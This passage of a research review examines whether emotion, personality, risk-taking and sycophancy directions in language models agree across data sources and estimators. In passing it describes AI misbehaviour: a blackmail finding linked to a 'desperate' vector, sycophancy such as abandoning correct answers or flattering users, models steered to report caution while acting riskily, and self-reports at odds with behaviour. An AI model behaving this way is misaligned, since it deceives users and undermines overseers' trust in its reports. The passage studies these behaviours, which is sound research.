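Written stories separated the emotions better in all seven cases, but the comparison changes the token position and the number of texts as well as the source. Most of these models are also not among the nine that the paper sets out to study. The reported significance test adds little. It compares ten values with three, and the ten share nearly all their data because they come from leaving out one story at a time. Its result of $p = 0.007$ is the smallest that such a test can give.

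Separation can also be a misleading measure of quality when the same neutral average is subtracted to compute every vector. If happiness is at $(1, 0)$, sadness at $(-1, 0)$ and neutral text at $(0, -2)$, the emotions are exact opposites, but subtracting the neutral point gives $(1, 2)$ and $(-1, 2)$, which have a cosine of 0.6. Moving the neutral text to $(0, -4)$ raises the cosine to 0.88 without changing the emotions. Jeong found no negative cosine between opposite emotions in any model and suggests that small models may organise emotions less by valence. He acknowledges that the result may be partly due to all activations pointing in similar directions. The shared neutral average could also contribute.

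The study does not report the cosine between the written and read vectors for the same emotion, which would show whether they agree. The cosine would probably have been low either way. At the noise ratio estimated earlier for stories, vectors from three and ten texts would have a cosine of only about 0.33 even if their true directions were the same.

### Removing what neutral text has in common

The effect of removing the neutral components is clearest in work on text written by people. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, used 7,417 Reddit comments from GoEmotions, a dataset with emotions labelled by people, to compute vectors for eight emotions in Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-3B. Each vector was the average for one emotion minus the average for the other seven. They combined the eight vectors into a valence direction by subtracting the negative emotions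 from the positive ones, then compared it with an ordinary mean difference between texts labelled positive and negative in two sentiment datasets.

| Model | Sentiment data | Cosine before removal | Cosine after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Film reviews | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Film reviews | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Tweets | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Tweets | 0.17 | 0.66 |

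The data are the same before and after the subtraction, so the rise in agreement comes entirely from the change in estimator. In both models, a single axis accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variance in neutral text at the layer used. The raw valence direction evidently lay largely along that axis, and subtracting that one component revealed most of the agreement.

Cleaning the directions changed the accuracy of classifiers trained on the eight emotion scores by less than one percentage point, presumably because a classifier can cancel a shared axis. In steering, however, the cleaned valence direction moved the models' sentiment verdicts 3.5 to 8 times as far as the raw one at the same strength, and on tweets its effect came close to that of the sentiment direction.

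This agreement is convergent evidence for valence, but valence and sentiment are nearly the same idea. Khan and colleagues also removed the whole emotion subspace and compared the loss of accuracy with that from removing random subspaces, matching the size of the change. On tweets, removing the emotion subspace lowered accuracy by 2.4 points more than removing random ones in the smaller model, and by 1.1 points more in the larger. None of the effects on film reviews remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Khan and colleagues do not claim to have found a specifically emotional mechanism.

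### Faces and stories

Photographs of faces share no words with stories, so comparing vectors from the two is a much better test of the dictionary explanation. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise from three models that process both text and images (Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B and Ministral-3-8B). The seven sources were three sets of stories, two datasets of real faces (AffectNet and RAF-DB), generated portraits and generated scenes. They used the same estimator for every source, averaging the activations for each emotion, subtracting the average of all six emotions, removing the neutral components and setting the length to 1.

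Across 36 pairings of a text source with an image source in the same model, the vectors for the same emotion had average cosines of only 0.15 to 0.31. Yet story vectors steered all three models almost as well as face vectors did. When Xing and colleagues added Qwen3-VL's face-derived vector for an emotion while the model processed an image of a face, the log-probability of that emotion's name rose by 4.96 on average, and the log-probabilities of the other five names fell by 1.43. Random vectors had almost no effect.

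A further experiment suggests why. The team rotated the three models' activations into a common frame, averaged the vectors from all models and sources, and took the subspace that these averages span. The original vectors had average cosines of about 0.6 with their projections onto this subspace. In Qwen3-VL, the part of each vector inside the subspace steered slightly better than the whole vector. The part outside had very little effect, even though it was longer.

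If a story vector and a face vector each have a cosine of 0.6 with the same shared component, and the rest of each is unrelated, their cosine with each other is $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$. The measured values of 0.15 to 0.31 are not far below that. These low cosines are therefore compatible with both sources recovering one effective component, along with other components specific to text or to pictures. The averaging included the vectors under test, which slightly favours this result.

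The same study also shows a way to match emotion vectors between models with different activation spaces. Before any adjustment, vectors from Ministral-3 and Qwen3-VL had cosines near zero. Xing and colleagues fitted a rotation between the two models on 3,000 everyday photographs, without using the emotion vectors or their labels. After the rotation, the matched vectors for AffectNet faces had an average cosine of 0.47. Ministral's vectors then raised the log-probability of the intended emotion in Qwen3-VL by 3.33, whereas before the rotation they had almost no effect.

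### Sparse autoencoder features for emotions

Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026), in *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, used a different estimator. They gave seven Gemma and Llama models 9,870 texts whose writers had reported their own emotions, and asked which of six emotions each text implied. They collected the SAE features most active for each emotion at the last token of the prompt. They then switched off each feature in turn, measured how much the model's score for the emotion's name changed, and kept the features whose effect was concentrated on particular emotions. This left an average of 251 features per model, about three per layer for each emotion. Switching off the selected features in the last layers of Gemma-2-9B changed about 80 per cent of the correct answers.

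These features pass a causal test, but the test covers only naming emotions. Features in the last layers may represent the word "fear" that the model is about to write more than fear in the text it has read. Disgust relied on more features with weaker effects, and in some models those features divided between physical revulsion and moral disapproval. The splitting discussed earlier would therefore put any one of them at a wide angle to a story vector for disgust. Nobody has measured that angle here, and Claude's vectors don't provide the missing comparison. Jeong describes them as SAE features, whereas the teams that followed the procedure describe averages over stories.

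Scherbakov and colleagues chose not to use SAEs, citing evidence that SAEs miss a model's true features and do worse than simpler methods. They propose stories as a scalable alternative. Two language models wrote just over two million stories for the 1,036 concept pairs, at a cost of about 500 dollars. Vectors from one model's stories classified the other model's stories with a median AUROC of at least 0.993. This is strong evidence that the results repeat across story writers, but every vector was computed the same way, as a mean difference.

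| Study | What changes | Estimator | Cosine between the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| van der Ben and colleagues | Writer of the stories | Same | None given |
| Jeong | Written or read text, token position, number of texts | Same | None given |
| Xing and colleagues | Stories or images | Same | 0.15 to 0.31 |
| Scherbakov and colleagues | Prompt format | Same | 0.92 to 0.97 |
| Khan and colleagues | Removal of neutral components | Changed | 0.04 to 0.23 before, 0.55 to 0.72 after, with a sentiment direction |
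| Shu and colleagues | SAE features chosen by effect | Changed | None given |

Most of this work therefore tests whether one estimator gives the same result on different data. This can reveal errors that come from the data, such as those caused by a story writer's habits, but not errors caused by the mean-difference method itself.

### Arrangement or single vectors

Because cosines between single vectors are often low, several of these teams examine which emotions lie near each other. Campbell and Fiske's fourth criterion requires something similar.

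One argument for comparing the arrangement of emotion vectors, rather than individual vectors, is that the arrangement can survive noise. Suppose every vector has a cosine of 0.6 with its true direction and the rest is unrelated noise. If the true cosine is 0.5 for one pair of emotions and 0.2 for another, the measured cosines shrink to 0.18 and 0.07, but the first pair is still the closer one. The arrangement also stays the same when the whole space is rotated, so it can be compared across models. And a set of 171 emotions has 14,535 pairs, which give far more chances to find a mismatch than a single cosine does.

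How much a match counts depends on the measure. Xing and colleagues use linear CKA, which compares all the products between vectors in one set with those in another and equals 1 when the arrangements are identical. Between different sources in the same model its median was 0.90. But six emotions leave little room for two arrangements to differ. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of variance along the five possible axes in each set, two arrangements with no relation to each other would on average score about

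$$\frac{1}{5\sqrt{\sum p_i^2 \sum q_i^2}}$$

For one set of stories and the AffectNet faces in Qwen3-VL, this is about 0.75, based on the published shares. The team's other measure compares two arrangements of the emotions by the rank correlation between their 15 distances, which would average about zero if the arrangements were unrelated. Its median was 0.95 when only the model changed and 0.66 when only the source of the examples changed, so the source affected the arrangement more than the model did.

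Most of the disagreement came from one dataset, RAF-DB. The median rank correlation was 0.04 between RAF-DB's faces and the other sources, and 0.75 among the others. RAF-DB's vectors put disgust near happiness and fear near anger. In Qwen3-VL, only 8 per cent of the 50 test images closest to the disgust vector showed disgust, and most of the others were happy or neutral faces. Yet the same vectors correctly classified 60 per cent of the disgusted faces when used to choose among the six emotions. Vectors can evidently be arranged unusually and still distinguish the emotions, so a failure to match other sources is weak evidence against any one vector.

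Two sets of emotion vectors can also have the same arrangement and still be separate representations. A model might keep one map of emotions for the characters it reads about and another, similarly arranged, for the tone of its own reply. Steering with a vector from one might then have none of the effects of steering with its counterpart from the other. The arrangement could also come from human language. People who label or write about emotions confuse disgust with anger, and Shu and colleagues found that the features for those two emotions tend to be active on the same texts (correlation 0.48). Disgust and anger are also close in most of Xing's sources. This is a rare case of agreement between estimators, but it may come from the same human confusion. Surprise goes with joy in Shu and colleagues' SAE features but lies near fear in most of Xing's sources.

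A matching arrangement of emotion vectors is therefore the better evidence that a model has an organised set of emotion concepts, especially one ordered by valence. It is poor evidence about a particular emotion, because valence could account for much of the match and does not capture what distinguishes desperation from grief. The blackmail finding concerns a particular emotion, so supporting it would require showing that a "desperate" vector from another source or estimator has the same effect on the same behaviour, which none of these replications tested.

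## Big Five personality and risk-taking: self-description against behaviour

If a language model has a trait such as recklessness, the trait should affect both its answers about itself and its actions. Self-description and behaviour are therefore two separate sources of data for finding the trait's direction, and psychologists have long compared them in people. The Big Five, a widely used personality framework, scores people on extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness and emotional stability (or its opposite, neuroticism). Psychologists derived these traits from questionnaire answers that tend to vary together, and they usually measure them by questionnaire too.

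### Directions from fictional characters

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, looked for Big Five directions in Llama-3.3-70B. They had the model answer a 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, giving a rating and a short explanation for each item. They used the ratings to score each character on each trait, and turned the explanations into a description of the character. They then put this description in the prompt while the model answered ten general questions.

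They then averaged the activations of all characters with the same score $s$ on a trait and fitted a linear regression, $s = w \cdot a + b$, where $a$ is the averaged activation and $w$ is the trait direction. Directions for different traits were nearly at right angles, and directions for the same trait taken from different token positions aligned reasonably well. The directions also cleanly separated adjectives describing high scorers on each trait from those describing low scorers.

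Steering worked only in a narrow test. The model had to choose the five statements that suited it best from a list of ten, half extraverted ("I make friends easily") and half introverted ("I keep in the background"). The best vector shifted the model's choices steadily from one kind to the other as the steering strength changed. When the prompt also described an extraverted character, steering had no visible effect at any strength. Steering barely changed answers to open-ended questions.

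*The Steerable Self* also compared steering methods, using small Llama models. Ordinary activation addition raised the Big Five scores given by a judge by about 25 per cent at the best layer, while steering with probes was unreliable. This fits the results for truth, where the best classifiers were worse at steering than the mean difference.

### Why traits can look separate or entangled

Big Five directions are not always independent. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) studied LLaMA-3-8B and a Mistral model, using both unconstrained directions and directions forced to be perpendicular. They conclude that the traits occupy a "slightly coupled subspace", although their abstract calls the dependence between directions substantial. Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, cite this study as also showing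 that perpendicular directions can still have overlapping effects on behaviour. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) also attributes the difficulty of steering several traits at once to interference between vectors, and addresses it by training each new vector on activations already steered by the earlier ones.

The disagreement about angles could come from the models, but the choice of estimator could also produce it. Suppose a model represents agreeableness along one axis and conscientiousness along another, without noise, and that the two traits have a correlation of $r$ among the characters. Agreeable characters are then also more conscientious on average, so the mean difference for agreeableness is $(1, r)$ and the one for conscientiousness is $(r, 1)$. Their cosine is

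$$\frac{2r}{1+r^2}$$

which is 0.8 when $r = 0.5$. A regression on the individual characters corrects for the correlation and returns $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, whose cosine is 0.

Frising and Balcells, however, averaged the activations of characters with the same trait score before fitting. Average conscientiousness still rises with agreeableness score, so the averaged points lie along $(1, r)$ and the regression can't separate the two traits. The right angles they found therefore need another explanation. The traits may be only weakly correlated among their characters, or noise may have pushed the directions apart. A score from ten five-point items can take only 41 values, so each fit had at most 41 averaged points per question in 8,192 dimensions. Each trait groups the characters differently, so chance differences between groups would vary by trait. The success with adjectives shows that the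 directions are not only noise.

The same study also used singular-value decomposition, which finds the axis of greatest variance without using the scores. The resulting directions aligned across traits and failed to steer the model, although the other estimator had separated the traits using the same activations.

Mean differences can also share a component that comes from how the characters were scored. Zai and colleagues built vectors for eight "functions" from Carl Jung's theory of psychological types, which is less well validated than the Big Five. Each vector was the mean difference between the ten highest- and ten lowest-scoring characters. They tested how well two of these vectors could rebuild a vector for an unrelated pair of functions. A random vector of length 1 would leave a residual of 1, but the unrelated vectors left only 0.77 on average in Llama and Qwen and 0.38 in Gemma.

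The scoring formula gives statements in favour of a function a weight of 0.7 and statements against it a weight of 0.3. A character who strongly agreed with everything would score 70 out of 100 on every function, and one who strongly disagreed with everything would score 30. All eight vectors could therefore partly reflect a general tendency to agree.

### Four sources for a risk-taking direction

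The Big Five studies mostly test directions on descriptions and questionnaires. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) also tested behaviour in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They built risk-taking directions in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using nine methods from four families. Six methods use the same estimator, a mean difference at the last token of the prompt, so the methods differ mostly in their data.

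The study measured behaviour with two gambling games. In the Columbia Card Task, the model chooses how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. Most cards add points, but a loss card ends the round with a penalty. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, the model chooses how many times to pump a balloon that earns money with each pump and bursts at an unknown point. For self-report, the study used a questionnaire about 30 risky activities and a general Big Five questionnaire with no mention of risk. It scored the Big Five answers using a profile that links risk-taking in people to high extraversion and openness and low neuroticism, agreeableness and conscientiousness.

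They steered each model towards and away from risk and divided the gap between the two results by the standard deviation of the gaps that random directions produced. They counted an effect only if it exceeded 3.5 standard deviations. The table gives the median effects.

| Family | What the direction contrasts | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | Orders to take or avoid risk in the game | 6.2 | 33.4 on risky activities, 6.9 on the Big Five |
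| Own choices | Games in which the model chose a high or a low number | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Risk descriptions | People who seek or avoid risk | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | People with a risk-taker's or a cautious person's personality | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Directions from descriptions of people passed the threshold in 31 of 40 self-report tests but in none of 40 behavioural tests. Directions from the models' own choices passed in all 16 behavioural tests. Putting the same texts in the prompt moved the models about 11 times as far as steering did, and the descriptions still affected self-report much more than behaviour, so weak steering doesn't explain why the descriptions failed on behaviour. The balloon game is a weakness of the behavioural tests, because its scores rest on the roughly 4 per cent of probability that the models gave to valid answers.

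The strongest behavioural vectors may not represent a disposition. Kocielnik and colleagues sorted versions of each game by how far the model chose to go, but the versions also differed in their stakes and, in the card game, in the number of loss cards. A model that turns over more cards when the odds are better is not taking more risk. The own-choice vector could therefore represent how favourable the game is, which would explain why it works so well in the game it came from and why the vectors from one game kept only 7 per cent of their effect in the other.

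### Angles between the families

Kocielnik and colleagues call behaviour and self-report two channels. They compared the average absolute cosine between directions that move the same channel with the average between directions that move different channels. The gap averaged 0.41 and ranged from 0.35 to 0.53 across the models. The comparison excludes task instructions, which seem to move both channels, leaving two own-choice directions and five from descriptions. These seven can be split into groups of two and five in only 21 ways, so the smallest possible $p$-value is 1/21, or 0.048. All four models gave that minimum, which is not very informative, but the gap is similar in size in each.

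The angle between two risk-taking directions depends mainly on the kind of data used to find them. In a regression across all nine methods, the pair of method families the directions came from explained 60 per cent of the variation in their cosine, compared with 4.5 per cent for the layer and 0.6 per cent for the model.

Shared methods would also produce this pattern. Four of the five description methods recorded activations over the same neutral snippets, and both own-choice methods recorded them at the moment of decision. Wording and token position could each make directions in the same family more similar, just as the format of the text affected the vectors for evil. Kocielnik and colleagues reply that token position alone does not explain which channel a direction moves, because prompting with the same texts ranked the methods similarly (a rank correlation of 0.62). But this evidence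 is about the directions' effects, not the angles between them.

Two vectors with a low cosine can still share a small component that produces most of their effects, as seems to happen with emotion vectors from faces and stories. To check, the team removed the directions of the other channel's families from each vector before steering, using the same subtraction that removes neutral components from emotion vectors. Vectors from task instructions kept 97 per cent of their effect on behaviour and 102 per cent of their effect on self-report. Vectors from own choices kept 92 per cent of their effect on behaviour. The small overlap between the channels therefore contributes very little to the effects.

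Within self-report, by contrast, removing the directions of all the other self-report families together left only 7 per cent of the risk descriptions' effect and 33 per cent of the Big Five profiles' effect. Much of the effect of both kinds of description seems to have the same source, although the Big Five profiles never mention risk.

Separate steering vectors can still rely on the same later computation. Removing other families' directions from the model's activations at every layer, instead of from the vector, reduced the steering effects to 32–61 per cent of their original size. The shared computation may have little to do with risk, though, and could be whatever the model uses to answer on a scale.

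### Removing the instruction to choose a large number

Task instructions seemed to be the only family that moved both channels. But one of their texts tells the model to flip as many cards as possible, so the resulting vector could represent "choose a large number" instead of "take risks". To test this, Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve control directions, most of them from contrasts that do not mention risk. One contrasts an order to turn over many cards with an order to turn over few. Another contrasts choosing a large number with choosing a small one in answer to everyday questions, such as how many copies to print. A third contrasts sentences about 12 cards with sentences about 12 boxes, so that only the vocabulary changes.

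In all four models, the vector from the "take maximum risks" instruction was closer to the vector from the "many cards" control than to the vector from the other kind of task instruction, which states an intention to pursue gains. Steering with the control vector also moved the log-odds of a high choice in the card game by 2.9, compared with 1.9 for the risk vector.

After the team removed all twelve controls from the vectors, the task-instruction vectors kept only 32 per cent of their effect on behaviour, with an interval of 18 to 47 per cent. The remaining effect never passed the threshold, even at eight times the standard strength. The vectors from the model's own choices kept 74 per cent of their effect on behaviour. The three families of vectors that change self-report kept 64 to 66 per cent of their effects on it.

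This control may remove too much, because players also take risks in both games by choosing large numbers. Kocielnik and colleagues accept that the cues may be part of the intended strategy. Asking how many cards to leave face down would separate risk-taking from choosing large numbers, because the riskier answer would be the smaller number.

The controls also raise a problem for self-report, because the directions for choosing large numbers affected Big Five questionnaire results in the same range as the risk-taking directions. A measure of risk-taking fails the discriminant half of the multitrait-multimethod test if an instruction about numbers also changes its scores.

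### Steering the two channels in opposite directions

Kocielnik and colleagues next mixed a behaviour direction $B$ with a self-report direction $S$:

$$v \propto (1-\beta)\,B \pm \beta\, S$$

The weight $\beta$ ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Adding the two vectors moved behaviour and self-report together in 91 per cent of cases. Subtracting one from the other moved them in opposite directions in 69 to 89 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The same model can therefore be made to report caution while taking more risk. Agreement between behaviour and self-report is weak evidence that they have a common source, because adding two unrelated vectors is enough to produce it.

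### The gap between models

A gap between self-report and behaviour also appears without any steering. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about habits specific to language models, such as refusing harmless requests, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times. The answers formed five consistent factors. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary prompts. Three language models rated all of them, and 151 people rated a subset of 300. The table gives the correlations across models.

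| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and language-model judges | People and language-model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | -0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | -0.14 | -0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | -0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and language models agreed moderately when rating how the models behaved, so the ratings carry information. The models' self-descriptions were almost unrelated to people's ratings. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations above average. Verbosity is a partial exception, but with only 25 models the interval for its correlation runs from -0.18 to 0.70, and self-reported verbosity had a correlation of only 0.12 with the number of words a model wrote.

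The questionnaire's items agreed closely with one another (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency, was at least 0.93 for every factor). But when Contreras asked about the same habits through short scenarios with four possible answers, the models' ranking was unrelated to their ranking on the direct questions (average correlation -0.07). The models' self-reports therefore differed between question formats, as well as from their behaviour.

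These correlations are measured across models, while steering compares a model with a steered version of itself, so neither result implies the other. Training could teach every model to describe itself as a careful assistant, however it behaves, which would hide a link between self-report and behaviour that exists within each model.

### Two traits, one trait or the format

The risk-taking results could mean that a single word covers two traits, describing oneself as bold and acting boldly. People show a similar pattern. In a large 2017 study that Kocielnik and colleagues cite, Renato Frey and colleagues found that questionnaires about risk agreed with one another, while behavioural tasks correlated only weakly with the questionnaires and with each other. The removal experiments support this reading, because neither self-description nor behaviour needs the other's directions. But the evidence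 for a trait of acting boldly is weak, since the directions for behaviour hardly transfer from one game to another.

Alternatively, the model could have a single disposition that later layers express differently in answers and in actions. A direction for that disposition should move both, and no method found one that still did so after quantity cues were removed. This is only limited evidence against a single disposition, because none of the methods searched for such a direction. In separate research by Jan Betley and colleagues, models fine-tuned on risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking, so training can at least connect behaviour to self-description.

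A third interpretation is that the directions mostly reflect the format of the task. This fits the behavioural results best, because the vectors work mainly in the game that produced them, and the odds in each version of a game are an obvious cue. It is less convincing for self-report, where Big Five profiles changed answers about risky activities without mentioning risk. However, the similar wording of the descriptions and the Big Five questionnaire ("someone who ...") may explain part of this effect.

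Better extraction data could help decide between these readings. A researcher could give the model games with identical odds, vary only the character described in the prompt, and extract a vector by contrasting the bold choices with the cautious ones. If the vector also worked in the other game and on the questionnaires, a single disposition would be more likely. If it worked in both games but not on the questionnaires, two traits would be the better explanation. If it worked only in its own game, that would support the format reading.

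## Sycophancy: one word, several directions

Like risk-taking, sycophancy covers several behaviours. A model may abandon a correct answer because the user insists it is wrong. It may praise poor work, such as a bad wedding toast. Or it may accept a false premise, for instance by reassuring a teacher who has told a class that blood is blue inside the body. In each case the user hears something welcome but untrue. Chen and colleagues used a single persona vector for sycophancy, as they did for evil, but a model could produce these behaviours for unrelated reasons.

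Different measures of sycophancy do not all change together during training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy benchmarks on three families of open models, at stages of training from the base model, which only predicts text, to the finished assistant.

| Model | Gives up a correct answer under pressure | Sides with the user's stated opinion | Validates the user or accepts the user's framing |
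|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% to 42.6% | 71.4% to 91.7% | 41.2% to 74.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% to 67.9% | 71.6% to 93.5% | 52.9% to 86.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% to 45.7% | 72.1% to 93.5% | 47.5% to 74.0% |

In all three families, the finished model gives up correct answers less often than the base model and flatters opinions more often. The comparison is imperfect because base models often write incoherent replies, and a model that has become better at mathematics has more reason to keep its answers. Still, a single disposition that grew during training should have raised all three columns.

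### Two question sets, one direction

The same study contains the closest agreement between sycophancy directions. Yang and colleagues took 450 questions from a collection by Ethan Perez and colleagues. In each, a fictional user gives a short biography, states an opinion and asks a question with two lettered answers. The researchers computed the mean difference between activations at the letter that agrees with the user and at the other letter. They repeated this with 300 questions from another collection. The cosine between the two directions was 0.89 to 0.96 in all six models they checked, which were the base and finished versions of each family.

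This is good evidence of reliability but weak evidence of anything more. Although the two sets share no questions, every question in both consists of a biography, an opinion and a choice between two letters. The estimator, layer and token position are also the same, so a bias in the method could affect both results in the same way.

The answer format does seem to have affected the results. Under strong steering, the models leaned towards answering "Agree" even when the user's biography made "Disagree" the sycophantic answer. Yang and colleagues attribute the lopsided steering results to a letter effect, although they had balanced the letters so that the direction would not encode a preference for one of them. In the finished models, steering at the chosen layer lowered the log-odds of the sycophantic answer by 0.76 to 1.33 but never raised them by more than 0.10. A second vector with a cosine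 of 0.9 to the first would probably behave the same way, so agreement between the two would not reveal the problem.

The team also steered the finished models on 20 open-ended prompts that asked for agreement with a debatable opinion, praise for weak work, confirmation of a false belief or approval of a bad plan. A language-model judge scored the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 100. The strongest positive steering raised the average from 23.0 to 49.5 in SmolLM3 and from 21.5 to 41.8 in Tülu, but only from 27.2 to 28.0 in OLMo. So in two models, a direction from multiple-choice questions about opinions also increased sycophancy in open-ended replies. With five prompts of each kind, the average can't show whether scores changed for all four kinds. None of the prompts tests whether a model abandons a correct answer.

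Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, started from the same persona questions but used a sparse autoencoder at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. They had a model rewrite each reply step by step to be more sycophantic, then less, which gave seven grades of sycophancy. They kept the features whose average activity rose or fell steadily across the grades, which gave them several features rather than one. Some have descriptions that fit sycophancy, such as formal honorific greetings in several languages, but another is described as marking lists in German and Russian. If this is feature splitting, a wide angle between any single feature and Yang's direction would not count as disagreement.

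### Facts and opinions

Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, used the same method to study different kinds of sycophancy. In their conversations, a user makes a claim, the assistant disagrees, and the user replies with something like "No, that's not right." The model under study then writes the next reply. Factual sycophancy means accepting a false claim that the assistant has just corrected, and opinion sycophancy means adopting an opinion after taking a neutral stance. For each kind and each model, they collected 500 replies that gave in and 500 that did not, and recorded the activation at the end of each reply.

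They trained logistic-regression probes on one kind and tested them on both. The table gives the AUROCs. The last row for each model is a control, a classifier given only which words the reply contains.

| Model | Trained on | Factual replies | Opinion replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Opinion | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Words only, same kind | 0.97 | 0.91 |
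| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinion | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Words only, same kind | 0.88 | 0.84 |

Vectors computed from mean differences showed the same contrast between the models. The cosine between the factual and opinion vectors was 0.84 in Gemma and -0.11 in Llama. In Gemma, steering with either vector changed either kind of sycophancy by 64 to 82 percentage points over the range of steering strengths. In Llama, the opinion vector changed opinion sycophancy by 59 points and factual sycophancy by 11. The factual vector changed factual sycophancy by 22 points and opinion sycophancy by 19.

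The same pipeline therefore found one direction in one model and two in the other. Baez and colleagues did not compare vectors from random halves of one kind of reply, but with hundreds of replies on each side, noise is unlikely to explain a cosine near zero. Gemma's high cosine is more doubtful. Its replies can be separated by their words alone almost as well as by the model's activations, and they tend to open in similar ways whatever the subject ("You are absolutely right to challenge me!" and "You're right to push back"). The activation at the end of a reply may partly reflect the stock apology the model has just written.

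Baez and colleagues also steered Llama with the two vectors separately, each at its own strength. At best, this cut factual sycophancy to 9 per cent and opinion sycophancy to 7 per cent without spoiling the replies, compared with 11 and 14 per cent for one combined vector. Two adjustable strengths should do at least as well as one, but the gain for opinions is large enough to be useful.

Sycophantic praise may also have its own direction. Baez and colleagues cite earlier work by Vennemeyer and colleagues, who used mean differences to find directions for genuine agreement, sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise, and could steer each one independently.

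### Three motives for agreeing

People agree insincerely from different motives. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) looked for three of these motives in Gemma-2-9B: warmth, approval-seeking, and fear of conflict. They wrote a persona prompt for each motive and a neutral one for an honest, balanced person, then ran the model on 948 situations involving social pressure under all four prompts. For each situation, they subtracted the activation under the neutral persona from the activation under each of the others, and ran principal component analysis on the differences.

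The leading components of the three sets are nearly the same and account for about 40 per cent of the variance. Jain and colleagues call this the shared sycophancy axis and find the differences between motives in the smaller components. At layer 18, the cosine similarity between the average differences is 0.87 for warmth and fear of conflict, 0.75 for warmth and approval-seeking, and 0.63 for approval-seeking and fear of conflict.

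Zero is the wrong baseline for these cosines. Suppose four prompts produce activations that are all equally far apart, as four unrelated prompts might. Any three of the points then form an equilateral triangle, so subtracting one point from two others gives vectors 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5. The measured values are all higher, so the three personas do resemble one another more than they resemble the neutral one. But 0.63 is only a little above what unrelated personas would give. (The study has controls with random directions and shuffled labels, but none with random halves of one motive's data.)

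A linear probe separated the motives perfectly from layer 14 onwards, but this is weak evidence by itself because each persona prompt uses different words. Jain and colleagues therefore wrote 80 scenarios without personas, in which the situation supplies the motive, such as a vulnerable friend or a hostile colleague. A new probe separated the three motives with 96.7 per cent accuracy at layer 18, though it could have been recognising the type of situation, which also differed by motive. The directions from these scenarios had cosines of only 0.08 to 0.12 with the directions from the personas. Averages over twenty scenarios per motive are noisy, but probably not noisy enough to reduce a strong match to 0.1. A probe trained on the personas reached 81.7 per cent accuracy on the new scenarios at layer 22, where chance is 33 per cent, after the researchers standardised the two sets separately.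 The persona and scenario directions therefore have something in common, but it is a modest part of either.

### Adding a direction and removing it

Jain and colleagues also tested whether their directions cause the behaviour, and got different results from adding and removing them. They added the average difference for a motive, restricted to its eight main components, while the model read a situation under the neutral persona. This reproduced 0.98 of the shift towards approval-seeking, 0.86 for warmth and 0.40 for fear of conflict. Removing the components from a model playing a sycophantic persona had little effect, never reaching 0.07 on their scale.

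If both results hold, the directions are sufficient for the behaviour but not necessary. Adding a direction shows whether later layers respond to it, while removing it shows whether the model depends on it in ordinary use. If the model represents a trait in several places, adding one direction would produce the behaviour, but removing that direction alone would not stop it. Two methods could then find different copies of the trait, as may happen with refusal.

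The two numbers make the evidence for this reading look stronger than it is. Adding worked consistently only for approval-seeking. For fear of conflict, the recovered share fell from 1.53 with four components to 0.40 with eight and 0.12 with sixteen, and Jain and colleagues call that result unreliable.

The figure of 7 per cent also doesn't measure a change in sycophancy. It is

$$\frac{KL_{\text{removed}} - KL_{\text{random}}}{KL_{\text{zeroed}} - KL_{\text{random}}}$$

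where each $KL$ measures how far an intervention moves the model's probabilities for the next token. The numerator compares removing the components with removing random ones, and the denominator uses the damage from setting the layer's whole output to zero. Zeroing a layer wrecks the model, so the denominator may be huge. Suppose that it moves the probabilities by 10 units, that switching from the sycophantic persona to the neutral one moves them by 0.5, and that removing random components has no effect. An intervention that turned the sycophantic model into the neutral one would then score only 0.05. A low score is therefore compatible with removing all of the sycophancy. A better yardstick would be the distance between the two personas.

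Jain and colleagues removed the components at only one layer and only at the last token. Later attention blocks could still use the persona prompt to restore what was missing. When Nadaf removed the persona subspace throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers disappeared. Removing the components at every layer and token, then having a judge rate the full reply, would be a much fairer test of whether they are necessary.

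### Agreeing with what is true

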